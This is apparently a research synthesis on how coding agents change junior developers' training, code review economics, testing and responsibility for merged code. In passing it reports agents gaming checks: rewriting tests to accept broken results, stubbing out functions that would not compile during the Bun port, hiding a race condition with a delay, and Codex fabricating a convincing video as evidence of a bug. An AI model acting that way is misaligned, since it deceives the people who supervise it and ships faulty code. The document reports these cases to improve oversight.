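These studies agree more than their headline results suggest. People tend to keep what they learn when they use AI to understand a problem, but not when they use it to avoid the problem. Beck, Kretz and Steinhagen could all accept that. No study here tracks juniors through months at a job, so Beck's nine-month ramp-up remains untested. *LACY* (2026), a paper on introducing developers to a codebase, gives a reason to doubt it, citing earlier research suggesting that AI tools help people who already understand a codebase more than they help newcomers.

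Working conditions may also lead juniors into the less useful habits. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of software engineering students, notes that juniors often face unfamiliar technology, deadlines they don't control and an expectation that AI will make them faster. Handing everything to the AI was the quickest approach in Shen and Tamkin's trial, so a junior whose manager rewards speed has a reason to choose it.

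### When Bob asks the tool instead of Alice

Juniors also ask AI questions they used to ask colleagues. In Glyph's example, the junior Bob can ask an AI tool, Mallory, instead of the staff engineer Alice. If Mallory's answer is right, Bob learns what he needed and Alice loses no time. If the answer is wrong and Bob notices, he has wasted some time and still has to ask Alice.

A wrong answer wastes a lot of time if Bob believes it. He builds on it, the mess grows, and he eventually asks Alice a question that rests on the misunderstanding. She has to untangle the mess before she can answer, and Bob may argue with her because Mallory seems unbiased. Glyph counts this time twice because it occupies two people, and more if other colleagues join in.

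Suppose that Alice needs ten minutes to answer a question and an hour to untangle a misunderstanding, and that Mallory is wrong 30% of the time. If Bob notices two thirds of the wrong answers, his questions take an average of eight minutes of Alice's time, compared with ten if he had asked her directly. If he notices only half, the average rises to ten and a half minutes, and Alice would have done better to answer every question herself. Whether the same tool saves her time therefore depends on how much Bob already knows.

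A better tool makes this matter less. If Mallory is wrong only 5% of the time, Bob takes three minutes of Alice's time on average even if he never notices an error. The best models of late 2026 may well be that reliable on questions that can be answered from the code or its documentation, but less reliable on questions about why a team made a decision that nobody wrote down.

The juniors interviewed for *From Junior to Senior* (Feng, Yun and Wang, 2026) made the same distinction. The study involved ten senior engineers and ten juniors with at most a year of full-time experience, in the summer of 2025. Juniors liked having a tool that could answer basic questions when seniors were busy. But one said an AI can't be expected to know the reason for a decision when it is "sitting in someone's head". Another's mentor ended their time together by telling the junior to ask ChatGPT any further questions.

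When Bob stops asking her questions, Alice also loses a way to find out what he misunderstands. She may then see his mistakes only in code review, and an agent may have hidden them by then.

### Reviewing code that a junior didn't write

All ten seniors in the study had mentored people through code review, design conversations or debugging. One described mentoring by asking juniors questions, such as why they had chosen an approach and what they expected to see next. Another found that engineers now offered fewer theories about a problem's possible causes, and that juniors often said something didn't work without guessing why.

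Some juniors had noticed the same thing in themselves. One said of AI-written code, "It has my name on it, but I have no idea why it works". Feng and colleagues also gave the juniors half an hour and an agent to find three bugs in an unfamiliar web application. Five of the ten fixed all three, but most said they understood little of the code. Six rated their ability to code without AI lower after the task than before.

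A senior can find such gaps by asking questions, but only if there is time. One senior warned that AI can generate so much code that reviewers either trust a junior too readily or become too tired to follow everything. Depierre considers 400 lines an hour the limit for careful review, so 2,000 lines of an agent's code take at least five hours to read before any teaching begins. A tired reviewer may write only the comments needed to get the code fixed, which are also the easiest for a junior to paste into a chat.

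Kretz and Steinhagen suggest including in the review checklist whether the contributor can explain the change without consulting the AI. This is close to Edward Yang's reason for addressing his comments to the developer instead of the agent. The check can also save the reviewer time, because a junior who can't explain the code can take it back and study it before a senior reads all 2,000 lines.

Feng and colleagues propose going further with "prompt and code reviews", in which a junior submits code along with two or three important prompts and a short, handwritten reason for the approach. When seniors in the study read juniors' prompts, they noticed things the code alone might not have shown. One saw a junior keep prompting without reading the answers, and another guessed from a question that its author felt overwhelmed. A third senior disliked the idea and compared it to questioning how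 someone had used Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Nobody has yet tested whether these reviews help juniors learn, and they give tired reviewers more to read.

Juniors may not need years of experience to check an agent's work carefully. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study, found that some newcomers did so after only a few months in the job, and recommends that companies teach new hires the habit. Plant would object that a careful junior can still miss a fault like the one in his script.

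### Who will supervise the agents later

A senior can avoid all this by supervising an agent directly. In the earlier example, a new junior's first 40 tasks take 50 hours of the senior's time. With the quick-to-check tool, the senior would complete 60 tasks in the same 50 hours. Over the next 50 hours of the senior's time, the trained junior would finish about 180 tasks. The tool would finish 60 again, or 120 if the senior had become skilled at using it.

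A senior with a deadline in the first 50 hours has good reason to choose the tool over a junior, and may always have another deadline after that. Checking an agent's work may make the senior a better supervisor, but it doesn't prepare anyone to take over when the senior leaves.

Companies may already be hiring fewer juniors because of AI, though the evidence is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records of millions of US workers and found no economy-wide loss of jobs. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found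 no clear fall in total headcount.

Canadian evidence points less clearly to AI. According to Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*, employment in Canada grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI, though generally more slowly for younger employees. A later Statistics Canada study, which Head Topics reported in November 2026, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. None of these studies shows whether employers who hired fewer young people did so to save on supervision.

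In *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI*, Microsoft executives Russinovich and Hanselman argue that AI gives companies an incentive to hire senior developers and automate juniors' work. They describe an agent that responded to a crash by adding a short delay. The crash came from two parts of the program running in an unpredictable order, so the delay could hide the fault without removing it. A junior might have accepted the fix once the tests passed, but an engineer who understood the timing problem could challenge it.

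They want companies to keep hiring juniors, accept that these hires reduce output at first, and pair them with "preceptors", senior engineers trained to teach on real products. Each preceptor would have three to five juniors for at least a year. The juniors' coding assistant would ask questions before generating code, and preceptors could read the chat logs to see what the juniors had misunderstood.

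The proposal makes teaching part of a senior's job but doesn't mention extra pay for it. It also gives no results from such a programme, and the number of juniors per preceptor is an estimate. If each junior needs five hours a week, four juniors take up half a preceptor's working week. A company that still judged preceptors by how much code they delivered would penalise them for teaching.

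## How much checking each view calls for

Neither a senior with four juniors nor a developer with a dozen agents has time to read everything carefully, so both have to choose what to check. A review is worth more if it also improves later work, and the views about juniors and tools differ on when it does.

### A rule for choosing what to review

A simple rule shows how much that disagreement matters. It is only an illustration, and the figures are invented. Review a piece of work if

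p × d × L + V > c

where

- p is the chance that the work contains a serious fault, even though it looks usable
- d is the chance that the review finds the fault
- L is the loss if the fault gets through, in minutes of work
- V is the learning return, in minutes that the review saves later
- c is the time the review takes

Multiplying p, d and L gives the average loss that a review prevents. Suppose 5% of the work has a serious fault, and a fifteen-minute review finds 60% of those faults. If a missed fault wastes 600 minutes, the review prevents an average loss of 18 minutes, so it is worthwhile even if nobody learns anything. If a missed fault wastes 300 minutes, the review prevents an average loss of only 9 minutes, so it is worthwhile only if V makes up the other 6.

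Reviewing a new junior's work can easily yield those 6 minutes. If one review in five teaches the junior something that saves the senior ten minutes on each of five later tasks, V is 10. For a tool, V is zero unless the user learns something or someone stores the correction. A user who has seen the tool's usual faults many times learns little from seeing another. But if one review in ten leads to an automatic test that saves the team 100 minutes, net of the time spent writing it, V is again 10.

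| Loss if the fault gets through | Value of the review if nobody learns | Value of the review if V is 10 | Does a fifteen-minute review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 3 minutes | 13 minutes | No |
| 300 minutes | 9 minutes | 19 minutes | Only with the learning |
| 600 minutes | 18 minutes | 28 minutes | Yes |

With these figures, the learning return changes whether to review the work only when a missed fault would waste between about 167 and 500 minutes. In that range, a senior should review a junior's work but could skip reviewing the same work from a tool that nobody is learning from. A fault in the payment code would probably waste much more than 500 minutes, so someone should review that code whoever wrote it.

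A reviewer can usually do a shorter check instead of the full fifteen-minute review. Suppose a five-minute look finds 40% of serious faults. If a fault wastes 600 minutes, the short look prevents a loss of 12 minutes on average, and the extra ten minutes of a full review prevent only 6 more. Leaving learning aside, the full review is better than the short look only when a fault wastes more than 1,000 minutes.

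A review that misses most faults is worth very little. The testers in Anthropic's permission study rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw. If d were that low, a review would save about 4 minutes on average when a fault wastes 600 minutes, so even a five-minute review wouldn't be worthwhile.

### When to check less

Two of the figures change over a junior's first year. Suppose that by the end, 2% of the junior's work has a serious fault, and the junior learns something from only one review in twenty. If a missed fault takes up 300 minutes, a fifteen-minute review is now worth about 6 minutes instead of 19, so the senior can skip it. The review is still worthwhile when a missed fault would take up more than about 17 hours.

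The policy for a junior is therefore to check heavily at first and taper as their record justifies it. Someone who still makes the same mistakes after a year needs as much checking as before, and a good record with exports is weak evidence of how a first attempt at payments will go. Reviewers already seem to follow a similar policy. Newcomers at Google received more comments than established colleagues, and *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) reports that newcomers also tend to get more attention in open-source projects.

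A tool that keeps the same model, instructions and tests is as likely to make a serious mistake on its thousandth task as on its first, so long use is no reason to check it less. The user should decide how closely to check each kind of task based on how often the tool fails at it and how much harm a mistake would do. For the export function, that might mean carefully reading the part that fetches the orders, running it on a large customer, and only glancing at the column headings. If the tool proves better at one kind of task than the user had assumed, the user can check that kind less but should keep checking the others as before.

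Each new model version needs another test. The user could rerun twenty old tasks of one kind whose correct results are known. The chance of seeing at least one failure is about 99% if the new version fails on a fifth of such tasks, but only 64% if it fails on one in twenty. This quick test will reveal a large decline but can miss a smaller one, so fuller checks during the first weeks are still worthwhile where a fault would do serious damage.

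In practice, reviewers also check agents' work less closely over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people on GitHub who had each reviewed at least ten changes written by coding agents. These reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines fell from an average of 1.01 per review to 0.79. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over roughly the same months of 2025.

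Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, mainly because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code would have the same effect, since reviewers have less to say about code that needs no changes. Vendors updated the agents during the study, so the code may have improved, but the researchers had no measure of its quality. Their results show that reviewers checked less over time, but not whether the quality of the code justified this.

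*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports an apparently opposite trend. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes merged into the sampled projects had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for human-written changes. Both findings could be true if more changes now get a review but each experienced reviewer says less.

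Reviewers report using different standards for human-written and AI-written changes. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners matching questions about both. For AI-written changes, 61.1% said they required more evidence, and respondents gave less weight to the author's track record. If they were still unsure at the end of a review, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

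People may act differently from how they answer surveys. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision labeled as human- or AI-written. The label had no clear effect. More complex code led developers to accept more faulty revisions, which is a reason to ask an agent for small changes.

### Corrections that last

A supervisor can raise V for a tool by making corrections that outlast the session, such as the automatic tests Glyph recommends. Glyph considers a repeated error an especially good reason to write a test, because if reviewers have noticed a few bugs of one type, they have probably missed others. Even reviewers who catch 60% of bugs miss two for every three they find.

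Suppose a fault occurs in 2% of tasks, takes up 300 minutes when missed, and gets past the reviewer 40% of the time. The team then loses an average of 2.4 minutes per task to it. A test that takes 45 minutes to write and always catches the fault makes up that time after 19 tasks, not counting the time reviewers save by no longer looking for the fault. If the agent runs the test itself, it can also fix the fault before anyone reads the code. The test will also catch the same mistake by the next junior developer, though a junior should get an explanation as well.

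The agent must not be able to change the test, or at least someone has to notice when the test changes. Addy Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, advises reading changes to tests more carefully than changes to the code, because an agent may break something and then rewrite the test to accept the broken result. In the export example, the agent could change the expected number of rows from a thousand to a hundred, and every test would pass.

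Reviewing the plan can reveal that a team is building the wrong thing, which tests can't do. *socialize the plan* (2026) describes how one team began reviewing plans after its first large AI-written change. An objection to the design of handwritten code is annoying because much of the work may go to waste, but an agent can quickly produce new code from a revised plan. The team now asks colleagues to comment on the plan, and on how its author will verify the result, before the agent starts. Whoever runs the agent is responsible for checking the code.

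Claude Code's users already seem to judge plans more carefully than permission requests. Colleagues can also teach one another while discussing a plan, which keeps some of the teaching a junior gets from code review. But a plan to "fetch the customer's orders and write them to a spreadsheet" looks sensible and can still produce an export that stops at the hundredth order. To catch that, the team needs a test or someone who knows about the limit.

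### Does a person still have to read the code?

In *How to Kill the Code Review*, Ankit Jain predicts that human code review will end in 2026, partly because reviewers couldn't keep up even when people wrote all the code. Jain runs a company that makes developer tools, but the pressure on reviewers is real. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *New trend*, engineering directors began saying in early 2026 that the bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing it.

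Agarwal and colleagues studied what practitioners believe about this and why. They collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads that mentioned code review, and had a language model label the arguments in a sample of 3,100. They then used the labels to build, largely by hand, a map of 26 factors and 67 links between them. The writers of the articles and threads mostly agree that agents produce code faster than people can read it, but disagree about whether teams should spend more time on review, let AI do it, or worry most about no longer understanding their own systems.

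On the researchers' map, people review less carefully and miss more faults when they have more code to review. Polished code has the same effect because it makes reviewers less wary, while suspicion makes them more careful. One developer described reading AI-written code as if it came from "a junior dev who's super confident, but only moderately competent". The map also includes a vicious circle in which hurried reviews now may produce worse reviewers later, because people get better at reviewing by writing code and by reviewing it carefully.

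Practitioners disagree about whether fully automated review makes code better or worse, and about whether a formal review policy delays work. These two disputed links bear directly on how much to check. Agarwal and colleagues think the effect on delays depends on the policy. Requiring a person's approval for every change slows everything down, while requiring it only for risky changes lets the rest through quickly.

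The map shows what people argue, and the researchers present it as a theory for others to test. Vendors wrote some of the sources, and AI may have written others. The map is still useful because it suggests that people who seem to contradict each other are often talking about different parts of the problem. In terms of the review rule, some want to reduce p, others care most about L, and others think their opponents have left something out of V.

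In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Dan Luu wants to reduce p through testing. Luu is comfortable shipping code that no person has reviewed, largely because of a decade at Centaur, a processor design company. Engineers there reviewed code only when someone wanted a second opinion on a tricky part. About 1,000 machines ran tests around the clock for roughly 20 designers and 20 test engineers. A fifth of the machines repeated old tests, including those that had once found a bug, and the rest generated new ones. By Luu's account, the company shipped less than one significant user-visible bug a year.

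Most of those tests were randomised. The tester states a rule that should always hold, and a program checks it on huge numbers of generated inputs, so the tester doesn't have to choose each input and write down the expected output. For the export, the rule could be that the file has as many rows as the customer has orders. A program that generates customers with anything from no orders to several thousand would find the missing orders almost at once, even if nobody had thought to test around one hundred.

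If such tests catch 90% of serious faults before review, p falls from 5% to 0.5%. A fifteen-minute review that still finds 60% of the remaining faults then saves time overall only if a missed fault would take up more than 5,000 minutes, or about 83 hours. Luu could therefore be right to skip most reviews if the tests are that good.

Good tests take work. Luu estimates that Centaur spent about 55% of its effort on testing, and finds that models write poor tests by default. Their randomised tests often find real bugs within minutes but still miss basic cases, so a person has to direct the models. An agent's own evidence can also mislead. Luu once asked Codex to prove which change had introduced a bug, and it produced a convincing video of the bug appearing after a particular change. Luu then tried to reproduce the bug by hand and discovered that the video came from an artificial set-up built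 to show it.

Another difference is that Centaur's designers presumably understood the changes they wrote, so skipping review only meant doing without a second reader. When agents write the code, skipping review can mean that nobody has read it. Luu's experience is therefore better evidence for heavy testing than for leaving people out of the process.

Osmani says the amount of review should depend on what happens if the code breaks, how long the code will last and how many people need to understand it. Someone building a prototype with no users can rely on good tests and read only the parts that matter. A payment system should get tests, two different AI reviewers, a security check and a human reviewer who is responsible for that system. The danger comes when a project gains users but its developers keep their prototype review habits for a few months too long.

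His advice to "tier by risk, not by author" suits tools well. For people it goes too far if taken literally, because who wrote the code affects both how likely a fault is and how useful it is to correct it. A small change to a settings file may need only a glance when an agent or an experienced colleague wrote it, but a new junior might learn something from discussing the same change.

Others want people to keep understanding the code even if it has no faults. Geoffrey Litt, whose talk Willison (2026) describes, argues that developers need to understand what an agent has built well enough to keep contributing ideas. Agarwal and colleagues found many practitioners worried about "comprehension debt", which builds up as a team accepts code that nobody fully understands. Some thought this could happen even with careful reviewers, if they check only the overall design.

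On this view, V is hardly ever zero, because the reader learns about the system as well as about the tool. Suppose someone spends 15 minutes reading a correct change, and there is a one-in-three chance that this will save them an hour when the code later needs changing. The reading is then worth 20 minutes on average, even though there was no fault to find. Reading a script that someone will delete next week is worth nothing. The need for understanding is therefore a good argument for reading code that a team will maintain for years, but a poor one for reading every change.

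### A million lines in eleven days

Jarred Sumner's port of Bun shows what a supervisor can rely on when nobody has time to read all the code. Sumner created Bun, which runs JavaScript programs, and wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once, ported 535,496 lines in 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

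The port added just over a million lines. At Depierre's limit of 400 lines an hour, reading them once would take about 2,500 hours, or more than a year of forty-hour weeks. Sumner read many of them next to the original Zig code but relied mainly on other checks.

Sumner did much of the careful work before the agents wrote any Rust. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate each pattern in the code, and had Claude write the results into a guide. Agents wrote a second document on how long each piece of data must stay in memory. Sumner read both, then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest.

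One copy of Claude wrote each file, and two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw the changed code without the writer's reasoning and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. They caught plausible-looking bugs that Rust's own checks had accepted. One bug would have released a piece of memory while another part of the program was still using it. Osmani warns that models from the same family tend to miss the same things, which could have been a problem here because every reviewer was Claude.

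Bun's existing tests provided a more independent check. They were written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the new version, and a full run made more than a million checks. Sumner merged the port only after confirming that the tests were really running and that every one passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

For most of the 11 days, Sumner watched the agents' output for problems and fixed them by changing the agents' instructions, not by editing the code by hand. When Sumner asked the agents to get the code to compile into a program that runs, some replaced the functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins, and some wrote long comments to excuse their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and both problems stopped within a few hours. The learning return was large because one stored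 correction improved the work of dozens of agents, even though the models' weights hadn't changed.

The port still caused 19 known regressions, which the team has since fixed. One was much like the export bug. A temporary value left in the code cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects reached the new limit. The tests had missed it, presumably because none used so many files. After the merge, the team added more security reviews and constant randomised testing. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June 2026, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed the switch.

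The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* lists three conditions for repeating the rewrite: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough set of tests, and a willingness to spend a lot on AI. The port cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's listed prices. The agents also had the old Zig version to copy, so they could look up what a function should do whenever they were unsure. A team building something new has to decide what is right and write the tests itself, so it can't assume that one engineer could supervise a million lines of new features the same way.

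### Who answers for the code

Claude wrote the faults in the port, but Sumner merged it and had to answer for them. Most people who write about agents accept this arrangement. Osmani says whoever merges a change owns it, because nobody can call a model at three in the morning when the system fails. LLVM treats the contributor as the author of everything they submit, whatever tool they used. In *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), a study of open-source projects' rules, 74% of the AI policies explicitly required human involvement.

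At first, someone else also answers for much of a junior developer's work. If the export loses orders in the junior's first month, the senior who approved it should take a large share of the blame. A year later, the junior may answer customers' questions about exports, decide how to change them and take the call when they fail. Expecting that call gives the junior a good reason to try the export on a large customer before handing it over. Sharing responsibility can therefore make faults less likely, which gives the senior another reason to check less.

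A coding agent can also repair a fault at night if someone has set it up to do so, but it has no job or reputation to lose. Its supervisor has to use tests, instructions and checks in place of the caution a person would feel, and is still responsible for the result if those safeguards fail.

Reviewers notice when nobody has taken on this role. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 29.3% of respondents named unclear ownership as a reason to pause their review of an AI-written change, compared with 14.6% for a human-written one. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) found that reviewers were willing to spend time on AI-written changes if a person would explain them, respond to comments and maintain the code after it was merged. A junior who pastes review comments into a chat and can't explain the answer doesn't meet that standard, so the senior has to take responsibility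 for the change as well as check it.

Responsibility therefore limits how much one person can sensibly delegate, even if the tools need very little help. A developer who runs ten agents has to take all the night calls, whereas the lead of ten experienced developers can leave most of them to the people who wrote the code.
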